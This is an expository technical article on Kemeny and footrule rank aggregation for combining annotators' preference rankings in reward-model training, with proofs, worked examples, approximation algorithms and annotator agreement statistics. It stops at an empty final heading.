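# Kemeny and footrule aggregation of noisy preference rankings for reward modelling

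## What are Kemeny and footrule aggregation, and where could they enter reward modelling?

Rank aggregation combines several rankings of the same items into one ranking that represents the whole group. Borda and Condorcet studied it in eighteenth-century France as a problem about elections, and computer scientists began using it around 2000 to merge results from different search engines. Kemeny and footrule aggregation both choose the ranking with the smallest total distance from the rankings people gave, but they measure distance differently. Kemeny aggregation counts the pairs of items that two rankings put in opposite order. Footrule aggregation adds up how many places each item moves between the two rankings. The Kemeny ranking has the stronger claim to represent the group, but it is hard to compute when there are many items. The footrule ranking is easy to compute from complete rankings,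 and it has at most twice as many pairwise disagreements with them as the Kemeny ranking does.

The same task arises in training language models. Developers ask people to compare a model's outputs, then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. If several people judge the same outputs and disagree, the training process must resolve the disagreement somehow, even if nobody chose a rule for doing so.

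### From comparisons to a reward model

A developer starts with a set of prompts and samples two or more outputs for each from a language model. Annotators say which output they prefer, or put all of them in order. The reward model is usually a language model with its final layer replaced, so that it returns a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an output y. Training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the log-odds of preferring one output to another equal the difference of their rewards:

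$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

For each comparison, the loss is −log σ(reward of the preferred output − reward of the other output). The loss is small when the reward model scores the preferred output well above the other, and large when it scores the preferred output lower. Once the reward model is trained, reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards outputs with high reward.

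*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, gave the version of this recipe that most later work started from. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine outputs at a time, for a reward-model dataset of 33,000 prompts. Ranking made it faster to collect comparisons, since an order of four outputs contains 6 pairs and an order of nine contains 36. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because each output appeared in as many as eight pairs. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one ranking together in a single training step. They trained on these pairs without first combining rankings into a consensus.

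### Two distances and two consensus rankings

Suppose five annotators rank three outputs, A, B and C. One annotator gives the order ABC (best first), two give ACB and two give BCA. The collection of rankings for one prompt is called the profile.

Dwork, Kumar and colleagues (2001), in *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web*, set out the Kendall and footrule distances in the form that most computer scientists now use. The Kendall distance K between two rankings is the number of pairs they order oppositely. ABC and BCA disagree about A and B and about A and C, but agree that B beats C, so K = 2. The footrule distance F is the total number of places the outputs move between the two rankings. Going from ABC to BCA, A drops two places while B and C each rise one, so F = 4. The Kemeny ranking has the lowest sum of Kendall distances to the five annotators' rankings, and the footrule ranking has the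 lowest sum of footrule distances. With three outputs, both can be found by checking all six possible rankings.

| Candidate ranking | Disagreement cost | Sum of footrule distances |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | **6** | 12 |
| ACB | 7 | **10** |
| BAC | 7 | 14 |
| BCA | 8 | 12 |
| CAB | 8 | 16 |
| CBA | 9 | 16 |

The Kemeny ranking is ABC and the footrule ranking is ACB, so they differ only in the order of B and C. Three of the five annotators prefer B to C, which matches the Kemeny order. But four of the five put C second, while B's positions are scattered (first twice, second once, third twice). Moving C from third to second reduces its total footrule distance from 4 to 1, while moving B from second to third adds only 1 to B's. The footrule ranking therefore goes against the majority on B and C, and it has 7 pairwise disagreements with the annotators, compared with 6 for the Kemeny ranking.

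For each output and each position, the footrule algorithm adds up the distances between that position and the output's position in each input ranking. It then assigns outputs to positions so that the total distance is as small as possible, which is a standard matching problem that can be solved in polynomial time. Dwork and colleagues showed that finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard even with four input rankings, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to find it in polynomial time. A computer can still check every order for rankings as short as InstructGPT's, since nine outputs have only 362,880 possible orders.

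The Borda score and the Condorcet winner are two older ideas from voting theory. An output's Borda score is the number of outputs ranked below it, summed over annotators. Here A scores 6, B scores 5 and C scores 4. A Condorcet winner is an output that a majority prefers to every other output in pairwise comparisons. Here it is A, which beats both B and C by three to two. Some profiles have no Condorcet winner, because majority preferences can form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A.

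If a Condorcet winner exists, the Kemeny ranking always puts it first, but the Borda ranking may not. If the two ACB annotators in the example switch to ABC, A still beats both rivals by three to two, but the Borda scores become 6 for A, 7 for B and 2 for C. B scores highest because two annotators rank it first and the other three rank it second.

### When the choice of rule matters

With a single annotator, both rules return that annotator's ranking, and the total distance is zero. With two outputs, swapping them reverses one pair and moves each output one place, so F = 2K. The same ranking therefore minimises both sums, and both rules reduce to majority vote.

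The two methods can differ only when there are at least three outputs. With three, F is 2K for every pair of rankings except a complete reversal, where K is 3 and F is 4 rather than 6. Reversals account for the whole gap in the example. BCA is ACB backwards, so the footrule distance understates how strongly the two BCA annotators disagree with ACB, which makes ACB's total distance from the annotators' rankings too low.

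The choice of aggregation rule can affect the result only when a prompt has at least three outputs and more than one annotator. Most human preference data available now has only two outputs or only one annotator per prompt.

Preference data for reward models usually consists of comparisons between two outputs. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, call randomly sampled pairs with a Bradley-Terry fit the de facto standard. Lambert's regularly updated textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual interface as a graded scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which developers often reduce to a win or loss before training. Ratings of single outputs also exist, but developers commonly train on relative judgments.

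The number of people who judge each pair varies. On Arena, a public site where users compare anonymous models, only the person who wrote the prompt votes. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) takes 6,858 comparisons of AI-built websites from it. MultiPref, a research dataset, has four annotations for each of its 10,461 pairs, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from crowdworkers. But the experiments in *ResponseRank* (2025) train on just one of the four, drawn at random, to "simulate typical RLHF data collection", where RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the pipeline above. This is decent evidence that pairs usually get one judgment each.

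NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 is one of the more careful examples. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five independent judgments on each of more than 40,000 pairs, using a six-point scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. They kept the three scores that agreed best, discarded pairs where even those three lay more than two points apart, and rounded the average of the rest to a whole number. This is close to majority vote but not identical. For example, scores of −1, −1 and 1 average to −0.33, which rounds to a tie, so the pair is left out of reward-model training even though two of the three people preferred the first output. Kemeny and footrule aggregation would still give the same result as each other here, because each comparison has only two outputs.

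Much less is known about what the largest developers collect in private. Lambert calls human data collection one of the most opaque parts of the pipeline, and the balance between human and AI judgments behind current models is unknown. Some of these developers may well collect longer rankings from several people.

Longer rankings do appear in published work, but they often come from models rather than people. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) uses a reward model to rank responses in groups of five. One of its evaluation measures, the mean absolute error in rank, is the footrule distance divided by five. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a language model scores each output from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness. Rank aggregation fits more naturally where several models judge the same outputs. The consensus algorithm in *RewardAnything*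 (2025) merges judges' rankings by finding the longest sequence of outputs that a set number of judges order the same way. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) has models rank one another's answers and uses Kemeny aggregation by default, because it matched human rankings best and most consistently among the methods tested. It uses these rankings for evaluation and does not train a reward model.

The clearest example with human rankings is *CoVal*, an OpenAI project (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). *CoVal* asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four outputs for each of up to 20 value-laden prompts. In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked three outputs per prompt on a pool of 140 prompts. The researchers produced one crowd ranking per prompt by averaging each output's position across annotators, which gives the same order as the Borda score when rankings are complete. They used these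 crowd rankings to test written scoring criteria, but Kemeny, footrule and Borda can all give different rankings on data like these, with several outputs and many annotators.

### Explicit and implicit aggregation

A developer who has such a profile can combine its rankings before or during reward model training. Explicit aggregation first computes a consensus for each prompt, then trains the reward model on it. Implicit aggregation trains the model on every annotator's comparisons with a single loss, and fitting the model resolves any conflicts. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) formalizes implicit aggregation as training toward the pooled win probability, which is the chance that one output beats another, averaged over all annotators.

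Implicit aggregation amounts to a voting rule as well. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, lay out the argument, whose core goes back to Zermelo. Fix one prompt, let p(y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z, suppose every pair comes up equally often, and let each output have whatever reward fits best. Setting the derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to r(y) to zero gives

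$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \sum_{z \neq y} p(y, z)$$

The right-hand side is y's Borda score divided by the number of annotators. The left-hand side is larger for outputs with larger rewards, so the fitted rewards must rank the outputs in Borda order.

In the five-annotator example, the fitted rewards are about 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C, the same order as the Kemeny ranking. In the altered profile, where three annotators rank ABC and two rank BCA, the Bradley-Terry fit gives B the highest reward even though most annotators prefer A to B. Real reward models only approximate these fits, because they are trained on a sparse sample of comparisons and share parameters across all prompts. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* adds that oversampling some kinds of output changes the implied aggregation rule.

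Taking a majority vote on each pair before training, which *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes as standard, falls between the two routes. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the implied rule from Borda to Copeland, which ranks outputs by how many majority contests they win. The vote is explicit aggregation, but it handles one pair at a time, so the majority labels can form a cycle.

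A full consensus ranking removes circular preferences, but it also discards the size of each majority. All three majorities in the example are three to two, yet after Kemeny aggregation the training data contain A over B, A over C and B over C with no dissent, just as they would if all five annotators had agreed. If each output could take any reward, the Bradley-Terry loss would keep falling as the gaps between rewards grew, so no finite rewards would minimise it.

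*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also uses Kemeny-style aggregation, but after the reward model is trained. It repeatedly queries a generative reward model, a language model that writes out which of two outputs is better, on each pair and treats the vote counts as weights. When the votes form a cycle, it quickly approximates the Kemeny ranking by fixing the most lopsided pairs first and skipping any verdict that would contradict the order so far. Each output's reward is then proportional to the number of rivals it beats.

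Footrule aggregation could not simply take over that job, because it needs positions, which separate votes on pairs do not supply. If three annotators say ABC and two say CBA, the pairwise counts are the same as in the original example, three to two for A over B, A over C and B over C. The Kemeny ranking is therefore ABC in both cases, and the Borda scores also match, but the footrule ranking is ACB in the original example and ABC in this one. A developer who has already pooled the rankings into anonymous pairs can still run Kemeny or Borda on them, but not footrule.

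A footrule ranking could be a good enough substitute for a Kemeny ranking in three senses. Its total disagreement with the annotators' rankings could be close to the minimum, which is the only sense the factor-two guarantee covers. It could be close to the true order of quality, if there is one, but a ranking can fit five noisy annotators well and still be wrong. Or a reward model could learn more from it than from the raw comparisons. ACB has a total disagreement of 7, and the minimum is 6. That ratio would be the same if C really were better than B, and it doesn't show whether the three consistent pairs from ACB train a better reward model than the fifteen contested ones they replaced.

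## Why does the footrule ranking cost at most twice the Kemeny ranking?

The factor-two guarantee rests on an inequality between the two distances. For any two complete rankings of the same outputs,

$$K \le F \le 2K$$

Diaconis and Graham proved this inequality in *Spearman's Footrule as a Measure of Disarray* (1977). Summing it over all annotators gives the guarantee in one line, so the inequality is the harder part of the proof.

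### Why the two distances stay within a factor of two

F is at most 2K because we can turn one ranking into the other by swapping neighbouring outputs K times. While the rankings differ, some two neighbours in the first are in the opposite order in the second. Swapping them removes one disagreement and leaves the order of every other pair unchanged, so the rankings match after K swaps. Each swap moves two outputs by one place, so it lowers F by at most 2. F is zero once the rankings match, so it was at most 2K at the start.

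F is less than 2K when an output moves one way and later moves back. For instance, when ABC becomes CBA through BAC and BCA, B moves up a place and later back down, so F is 4 rather than 6. Hadjicostas and Monico state in *A re-examination of the Diaconis-Graham inequality on the symmetric group* that F equals 2K exactly when no three outputs appear in fully reversed order.

We prove the lower bound, K ≤ F, by counting. We number the outputs 1 to m by their positions in one ranking, and let π(i) be the position of output i in the other. Output i moves |π(i) − i| places, and F is the sum of these distances. The rankings disagree about outputs i < j when π(i) > π(j). We assign each disagreement to i if π(j) ≥ i, and to j otherwise.

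- If the charge goes to i, then π(j) is at least i and less than π(i). Only π(i) − i positions fit, and each holds one output, so i receives at most π(i) − i charges.
- If the charge goes to j, then i lies strictly between π(j) and j. Only j − π(j) − 1 numbers fit, so j receives at most that many charges.

Outputs that moved down can receive only charges of the first sort, and outputs that moved up can receive only charges of the second. So no output receives more charges than the number of places it moved, and summing over all outputs gives K ≤ F. For example, when ABC becomes CBA, A moves two places and receives two charges, C moves two places and receives one, and B does not move and receives none. An exercise in *Notes on the combinatorial fundamentals of algebra* (2020) uses a mirror image of this split.

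The count leaves a little room, because every output that moved up has at least one place to spare. F can therefore equal K only when the rankings are identical. Diaconis and Graham proved a sharper version:

$$K + T \le F \le 2K$$

Here T is the smallest number of swaps needed to turn one ranking into the other, when any two outputs can be swapped, however far apart. Hadjicostas and Monico describe the original proof of this bound as long and unintuitive, and offer a simpler one. *Pattern-avoiding shallow permutations* (2024) studies the rearrangements for which F is exactly K + T, called shallow permutations. Reversing three outputs A, B and C is an example, because K is 3, T is 1 (swapping A and C) and F is 4.

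Two rearrangements of nine outputs show both ends of the range. Moving the last output to first place creates 8 disagreements. That output moves eight places and the other eight move one place each, so F = 16. Exchanging the first and last outputs creates 15 disagreements, because each passes the seven outputs between them and they also pass each other. Only those two outputs move, by eight places each, so F is again 16. The footrule distance is the same in both cases, although the exchange reverses nearly twice as many pairs.

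### From two rankings to a whole profile

Write K(σ) for the disagreement cost of a ranking σ, and F(σ) for its total footrule distance to the same annotators. Then

$$K(\text{footrule}) \le F(\text{footrule}) \le F(\text{Kemeny}) \le 2K(\text{Kemeny})$$

The first and last steps follow from applying the Diaconis-Graham inequality to each annotator's ranking and adding up the results. The middle step holds because the footrule ranking minimizes the footrule total. Dwork and colleagues used this argument to recommend footrule aggregation as a substitute for Kemeny.

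The proof assumes nothing about noise. It does not require a true ranking, or annotators who are independent, competent or honest. The guarantee holds whether the annotators nearly agree or rank at random.

The chain of inequalities also gives a bound for each particular profile. The Kemeny cost is at least half the footrule total, so a developer can bound how far the footrule ranking is from optimal without computing the Kemeny ranking. In the previous section's five-annotator example, the footrule total was 10 and the footrule ranking's disagreement cost was 7. The Kemeny cost was therefore at least 5, so the footrule ranking's disagreement cost was at most 1.4 times the Kemeny cost. The true ratio was 7/6.

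The argument still holds under some changes to the method. In *Improved Differentially Private Algorithms for Rank Aggregation*, Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues (2025) hide individual rankings by adding noise to the statistics from which they compute the footrule ranking. The same argument then gives a factor of two plus an error term for the noise. The earlier private algorithm with an error term of that size had a factor of about five.

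### The matching algorithm

The footrule ranking is easy to compute because an output's contribution to the total depends only on its own position. If τᵢ(c) is the position annotator i gave to output c, then placing c at position p costs

$$W(c,p) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} |\tau_i(c) - p|$$

With m outputs, these costs fill an m-by-m table, and the matching picks one cell from each row and each column so that the total cost is as low as possible. Standard methods do this in time roughly proportional to m³. Kendall distance can't be written as such a table, because the cost of placing an output depends on which other outputs come before it.

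The median of the positions annotators gave an output minimises its total distance from those positions. If the outputs' medians are all different and fill positions 1 to m, no matching is necessary, because Dwork and colleagues note that placing each output at its median gives a footrule ranking. When several outputs have the same median, the matching determines which of them move to other positions, and it can move an output that most annotators prefer.

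### A Condorcet winner in second place

Suppose three annotators rank four outputs as follows:

- A > X > B > C
- B > X > C > A
- C > X > A > B

X beats each of the others two to one, so it is the Condorcet winner. The majorities among the other three form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. All three annotators put X second. A, B and C each come first once, third once and fourth once, so their costs are identical.

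| Output | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B or C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| X | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

For instance, A has positions 1, 4 and 3, so placing it first costs 0 + 3 + 2 = 5. A, B and C all have a median position of 3, so the medians do not form a ranking. If X is second, the outputs placed first, third and fourth cost 5, 3 and 4, for a total of 12. The total is 3 + 4 + 3 + 4 = 14 if X is first, 16 if it is third and 18 if it is fourth. All six rankings with X second therefore tie for the lowest total, so every footrule ranking puts X, the Condorcet winner, second.

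*Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) uses a formula that makes it easy to count a ranking's disagreements with the annotators. On each pair, any ranking disagrees with at least as many annotators as are in the minority. If it overrules the majority, the number of disagreements rises by the majority's margin. Here all six pairs split two to one, so every ranking has 6 disagreements plus 1 for each majority it overrules.

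| Ranking | Footrule total | Majorities overruled | Disagreement cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| X > A > B > C | 14 | C over A | **7** |
| A > X > B > C | **12** | X over A, C over A | 8 |
| A > X > C > B | **12** | X over A, C over A, B over C | 9 |

Because of the cycle, every ranking overrules at least one majority, so the minimum cost is 7. Three rankings reach it: X > A > B > C, X > B > C > A and X > C > A > B. The footrule rankings cost 8 or 9, depending on how the algorithm breaks ties. For A > X > B > C, the chain of inequalities is 8 ≤ 12 ≤ 14 ≤ 14.

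An increase from 7 to 8 is small compared with the doubling that the guarantee allows, but it changes which output comes first. A developer who keeps only the best output for each prompt would keep A, B or C, even though most annotators prefer X to any of them. Mathieu and Mauras (2018), in *How to aggregate Top-lists*, give a similar example with eight items, where voters rank only their top four. A generalised footrule algorithm puts the Condorcet winner second, and its ranking has an average of 5.8 disagreements per voter, compared with a minimum of 5.1.

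Giving the top positions more weight does not help here. Chen, Li and Feng (2012), in *A New Weighted Spearman's Footrule as A Measure of Distance between Rankings*, give a move between positions 1 and 2 weight w₁, a move between 2 and 3 weight w₂, and so on, with weights that never increase down the list. Matching still finds the best ranking, and the factor of two still holds against a Kendall distance with the same weights. In the four-output example, the weighted distance is 2w₁ larger with X first than with X second. Because every list places X second, raising w₁ increases the penalty for moving X to first and strengthens the preference for the wrong output.

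### How close the ratio gets to two

A larger version of the example comes much closer to the limit. It has nine outputs, A₁ to A₅ and X₁ to X₄, and five annotators. Annotator j puts Aⱼ first, then X₁, X₂, X₃ and X₄, then the remaining A outputs in numerical order. Four of the five annotators prefer any given X to any given A.

The Kemeny ranking puts the four X outputs first, then A₁ to A₅, for a total disagreement of 30. This is the minimum because the ranking agrees with the majority on every pair. Every annotator puts X₁ second, X₂ third, X₃ fourth and X₄ fifth, so footrule aggregation keeps them there and puts an A output first. A₁ and A₂ tie for first place, each giving a footrule total of 52, compared with 60 for the Kemeny ranking. The total disagreement is 42 with A₁ first and 45 with A₂ first, which is 1.4 or 1.5 times the Kemeny minimum. The rankings in this example are no longer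 than those InstructGPT's annotators produced.

Adding more X outputs raises the ratio further. With n annotators, n A outputs and s X outputs, the Kemeny ranking disagrees with each annotator about that annotator's favourite and all s of the X outputs, which makes ns disagreements. The footrule ranking puts one annotator's favourite first. Each of the other n − 1 annotators now disagrees about that output and the s X outputs, and also about their own favourite and the same s, which makes 2(n − 1)s. Disagreements among the A outputs do not grow with s, so the ratio approaches

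$$\frac{2(n-1)s}{ns} = 2 - \frac{2}{n}$$

This ratio is 4/3 for three annotators, 1.6 for five and 1.8 for ten. Therefore, no constant below two works for every number of annotators.

Each annotator's list differs from the Kemeny ranking mainly by moving one output to the top, a change for which F is twice K. It differs from the footrule ranking mainly by swapping two distant outputs, a change for which F is barely more than K. This difference in the ratio of F to K explains the result. The profiles were constructed to show what the theorem permits, so they aren't evidence of how annotators usually rank outputs.

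### Repairing the ranking with local swaps

A repair that Dwork and colleagues call local Kemenization fixes both examples and takes little compute. It builds a new list by adding the outputs in footrule order. Each output enters at the bottom and moves up one place at a time as long as a majority prefers it to the output directly above.

If the starting ranking is A > X > B > C, the new list begins with A. X enters below A and moves above it, because two of the three annotators prefer X. B enters at the bottom and stays there, because a majority prefers A to B. C stays below B, because a majority prefers B to C. The result is X > A > B > C, a Kemeny ranking with a cost of 7. In the nine-output example, the X outputs all move above the A output at the top, and the cost falls from 42 or 45 to 30.

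Each swap moves an output above a neighbour that a majority ranks lower, which reduces the total disagreement with the input rankings, so the repaired ranking keeps the factor-two guarantee. A Condorcet winner always finishes first, because a majority prefers it to any output directly above it. Likewise, if majorities prefer every output in one group to every output in another, the whole first group ends up on top. In web-search experiments with incomplete lists, Dwork and colleagues found that the repair typically improved the distances by 1 to 3 per cent, and they concluded that it was always worth applying.

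Local Kemenization does not always reach a Kemeny ranking, because it only compares neighbours. Suppose one annotator ranks the items ABC, two rank them BCA and two rank them CAB. Majorities prefer A to B and B to C, so local Kemenization leaves ABC unchanged. Yet ABC has 8 pairwise disagreements with the annotators, while BCA has 6. Reaching BCA means moving A past B and then past C, and the first swap increases the number of disagreements. Footrule aggregation would not produce ABC as the starting point here, because ABC has a footrule total of 16 and the minimum is 12. On longer lists, however, local Kemenization can stop before reaching a Kemeny ranking even when it starts from a footrule ranking.

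### When computing the Kemeny ranking is hard

For rankings that people produce by hand, nobody needs an approximation. A computer can try every order of nine outputs, and dynamic programming is much faster still. For each set S of outputs, it works out the cheapest way to arrange S at the top of the ranking. If c comes last within S, everything else in S stands above it, so the cost is

$$\text{best}(S) = \min_{c \in S}\Big[\text{best}(S \setminus \{c\}) + \sum_{b \in S \setminus \{c\}} n(c,b)\Big]$$

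where n(c, b) is the number of annotators who prefer c to b. Starting from the empty set, which costs nothing, the program works up to the full set. Nine outputs have 512 subsets, with 2,304 choices of last output between them. Twenty outputs have about a million subsets, which an ordinary computer still handles easily. At thirty there are about a billion, and memory becomes a problem.

We can draw an arrow from each output to every output it beats, and label the arrow with the majority's margin. If the arrows contain no cycle, the Kemeny ranking follows them. Otherwise, finding the Kemeny ranking means choosing which arrows to overrule so that no cycle remains and the total margin of the overruled arrows is as small as possible. Computer scientists call this the feedback arc set problem, and nobody knows a method that always solves it quickly when there are many outputs.

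Finding a Kemeny ranking is now known to be NP-hard for every fixed number of rankings from three upwards. With two, either annotator's ranking is a Kemeny ranking. Dwork and colleagues proved hardness for four rankings and left three as an open question, which two independent proofs settled in July 2026. Peters found one with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which produced the three-ranking construction in roughly four hours, building on its own earlier solution for five. Claude models then helped formalise the argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Madarasi (2026) gave the other proof in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*.

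Madarasi also shows that finding a Kemeny ranking becomes easy when more than two-thirds of annotators agree on each pair, because the majorities then cannot form a cycle and the order they give is the only Kemeny ranking. In a cycle of three, no annotator can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the shares of annotators holding each preference add up to at most two and cannot all exceed two-thirds. In the four-output example, support is exactly two-thirds on every pair, and a cycle appears. Madarasi's hard instances also have three annotators who split two to one on every pair.

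Even a long list may be easy to rank exactly. A program can split the list wherever majorities prefer every output in an upper group to every output in a lower one, then solve each group separately. In the four-output example, X beats every other output, so the program can put X first and solve only for A, B and C. *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation* (2025) develops stronger rules for finding constraints on the best rankings, because exact methods remain impractical on large instances. *An Analysis of Rank Aggregation Algorithms* (2014) uses dynamic programming to find exact Kemeny rankings and notes that the task is easier when the input rankings are close together.

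Hardness could matter when several model judges rank a hundred sampled outputs for one prompt, or when benchmark results for hundreds of models are merged into a leaderboard. A human annotator is unlikely to rank that many outputs completely. If annotators list their best few and all other outputs count as worse, the generalised footrule algorithm of Mathieu and Mauras keeps the factor of two, but matching loses its guarantee when omitted outputs could belong anywhere in the ranking. Footrule aggregation is therefore most useful as an approximation when software produces complete rankings or people pick their favourites from a long list.

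Matching also becomes a bottleneck at still larger sizes. Carmel, Das and Nguyen (2026), in *A Scalable and Unified Framework to Weighted Rank Aggregation*, consider lists so long that a single ranking does not fit on one machine, such as search indexes of 200 million papers. There is no known efficient way to split the matching across machines with so little memory. The paper's distributed method comes within a factor of about 1.75 of the best footrule total. By the chain of inequalities, this would guarantee only a factor of about 3.5 for Kemeny, so the paper also approximates Kendall distance directly and gets within a factor of about 1.9.

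### Better approximations than footrule

In the worst case, footrule aggregation does no better than copying one well-chosen annotator. Several methods have a stronger guarantee, including an adjusted version of KwikSort, though plain KwikSort only matches footrule's factor of two. KwikSort works like quicksort. It picks an output at random, puts every output that a majority prefers to it above and the rest below, then repeats the process within each part. In the four-output example, every possible choice leads to a Kemeny ranking. A Condorcet winner always comes first, because it goes above any other output the algorithm picks.

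The worst-case factors below come from several surveys of earlier work. Mathieu and Mauras give the factor for Borda, and Hillebrand and colleagues give the one for an adjusted KwikSort. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2026) gives the factor for Copeland. The last two rows come from *How to Rank with Few Errors* by Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy (2007), who devised the approximation scheme themselves.

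| Method | Disagreement cost at most |
|---|---|
| Borda | 5 × Kemeny |
| Copeland | 4 × Kemeny |
| Footrule | 2 × Kemeny |
| Adjusted KwikSort | 11/7 × Kemeny, on average |
| Best earlier randomised algorithm | 4/3 × Kemeny, on average |
| Approximation scheme | (1 + λ) × Kemeny, for any λ > 0 |

The approximation scheme lets the user choose how close to get to the optimal Kemeny score. It starts from an approximation that is faster to compute, then repeatedly moves single outputs and reorders stretches of the list whenever that lowers the score. Its running time is polynomial in the number of outputs for any fixed λ, but grows very rapidly as λ shrinks. *Parameterized Aspects of Distinct Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (2023) calls the scheme "not very practical".

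The approximation factors are a poor guide to which method does best on a given profile. Borda, which gives the same order as an idealised Bradley-Terry fit when every pair comes up equally often, has the weakest guarantee in the table. Yet it puts X first in the four-output example, where X has a Borda score of 6 and the others have 4 each. In the nine-output example, Borda's ranking has a Kemeny cost of 30 or 33, depending on how it breaks a tie between X₄ and A₁, while footrule's has a cost of at least 42.

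## What is the factor of two worth when annotators are noisy?

The factor-of-two guarantee rules out fewer bad rankings as noise increases, because it limits the footrule ranking to twice the Kemeny ranking's total pairwise disagreements with the annotators, and that minimum rises with noise. When annotators nearly agree, the minimum is small and so is twice the minimum. When they split on most pairs, a ranking can contradict the majority on a large share of those pairs and still have less than twice the minimum number of disagreements.

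### How many pairs can be wrong

For any pair of outputs, the minority share q is the fraction of annotators who order it against the majority. Suppose q is the same for every pair and the majorities form a consistent order. That order is the Kemeny ranking, and on each pair it disagrees with a fraction q of the annotators. A ranking that reverses a pair disagrees with 1 − q of them instead, which adds 1 − 2q to the cost. If it reverses a fraction f of all pairs, it costs

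$$\frac{q + f(1-2q)}{q}$$

times the minimum. This is at most two whenever

$$f \le \frac{q}{1-2q}$$

At q = 1/10, the theorem allows up to one pair in eight to be wrong. At q = 1/4, it allows half the pairs to be wrong, as many as in a random ranking on average. At q = 1/3, it allows even the complete reverse of the consensus. Footrule aggregation will usually do much better than this, but the theorem alone does not guarantee it.

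Developers are more likely to know how often two annotators agree than to know q. Two annotators agree on a pair if both side with the majority or both side with the minority, so the agreement rate is

$$a = (1-q)^2 + q^2 = 1 - 2q(1-q)$$

Solving for q gives the fraction of pairs that a ranking could reverse at each agreement rate.

| Agreement between two annotators | Minority share | Pairs that may be wrong |
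|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 6% |
| 80% | 11% | 15% |
| 73% | 16% | 24% |
| 68% | 20% | 33% |
| 63% | 25% | 48% |
| 55.6% | 33% | 100% |

The conversion assumes that all pairs are equally hard and that annotators err independently. Real pairs vary in difficulty, which makes the guarantee weaker still. Suppose annotators are unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the other half. They agree 75% of the time, so the formula would allow a ranking to reverse 21% of the pairs. But reversing an evenly split pair doesn't change the ranking's total disagreement with the annotators. A ranking could therefore reverse all of those pairs and half of the unanimous ones before its total disagreement reached twice the minimum.

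Independence matters because annotators who share a bias agree more often without being more accurate. The table counts departures from the majority, which may be wrong. It also assumes a large pool of annotators. If three people split two to one on every pair, two of them chosen at random agree a third of the time, but the formula gives 55.6% for the same minority share.

### How often annotators agree

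InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers. If those rates held for complete rankings, the factor-of-two guarantee would allow about a quarter of pairs to be wrong in the first case and nearly half in the second.

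Newer agreement figures vary widely and don't show that the problem has gone away. *TaP* (2025), which generates preference data automatically, measured human agreement near 80% on 300 samples, with ties allowed. At that rate, about 15% of pairs could still be wrong. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked people which of two arguments was more persuasive, and they agreed only 56.0% of the time. The average majority was 65.2%, which leaves a minority of just over a third, and on data like that the factor-of-two guarantee rules out almost no rankings.

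Some of the disagreement comes from ties. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers, and the researchers dropped one who agreed less with the rest. The other five gave matching verdicts 56% of the time, but 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice, so about 16% of all verdict pairs were opposite choices. If none of the matching verdicts were ties, agreement between definite choices would be about 77%, and shared ties would make it lower. Ties may also explain some of the disagreement in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), where three raters chose between two dementia-care responses or called a tie on 400 pairs. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That would correspond to 68% raw agreement if the three labels were equally common.

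People do not always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it suggests that many close pairs would stay noisy even if a developer hired only annotators with very similar preferences.

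Most large preference datasets can't be used to estimate an agreement rate. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) lists one annotator per prompt for both HH, Anthropic's dataset of 169,352 comparisons, and PRISM, which has 27,172. The paper's own dataset, Community Alignment, has at least ten annotators on each of 2,582 prompts, but they chose a favourite from four responses and did not rank the other three. *CoVal*'s complete rankings are better suited to the calculation. For each pair of outputs, Hitzig and colleagues count how often any two raters who judged it chose the same winner, which directly estimates a.

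### A correct ranking with an empty guarantee

A ranking can be good even when its guarantee is weak. Suppose two-thirds of annotators submit the true order and one-third submit its reverse. Every pair then has a minority share of one-third, so both the true order and its reverse satisfy the factor-two bound.

Footrule aggregation still returns the true order. More than half the annotators put each output in its true position, so that position is the output's median, and the medians give the footrule ranking directly. This ranking's total disagreement with the annotators is the minimum, not twice the minimum. The same argument works whenever more than half the annotators submit the same order, whatever the others submit.

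### Copying one annotator

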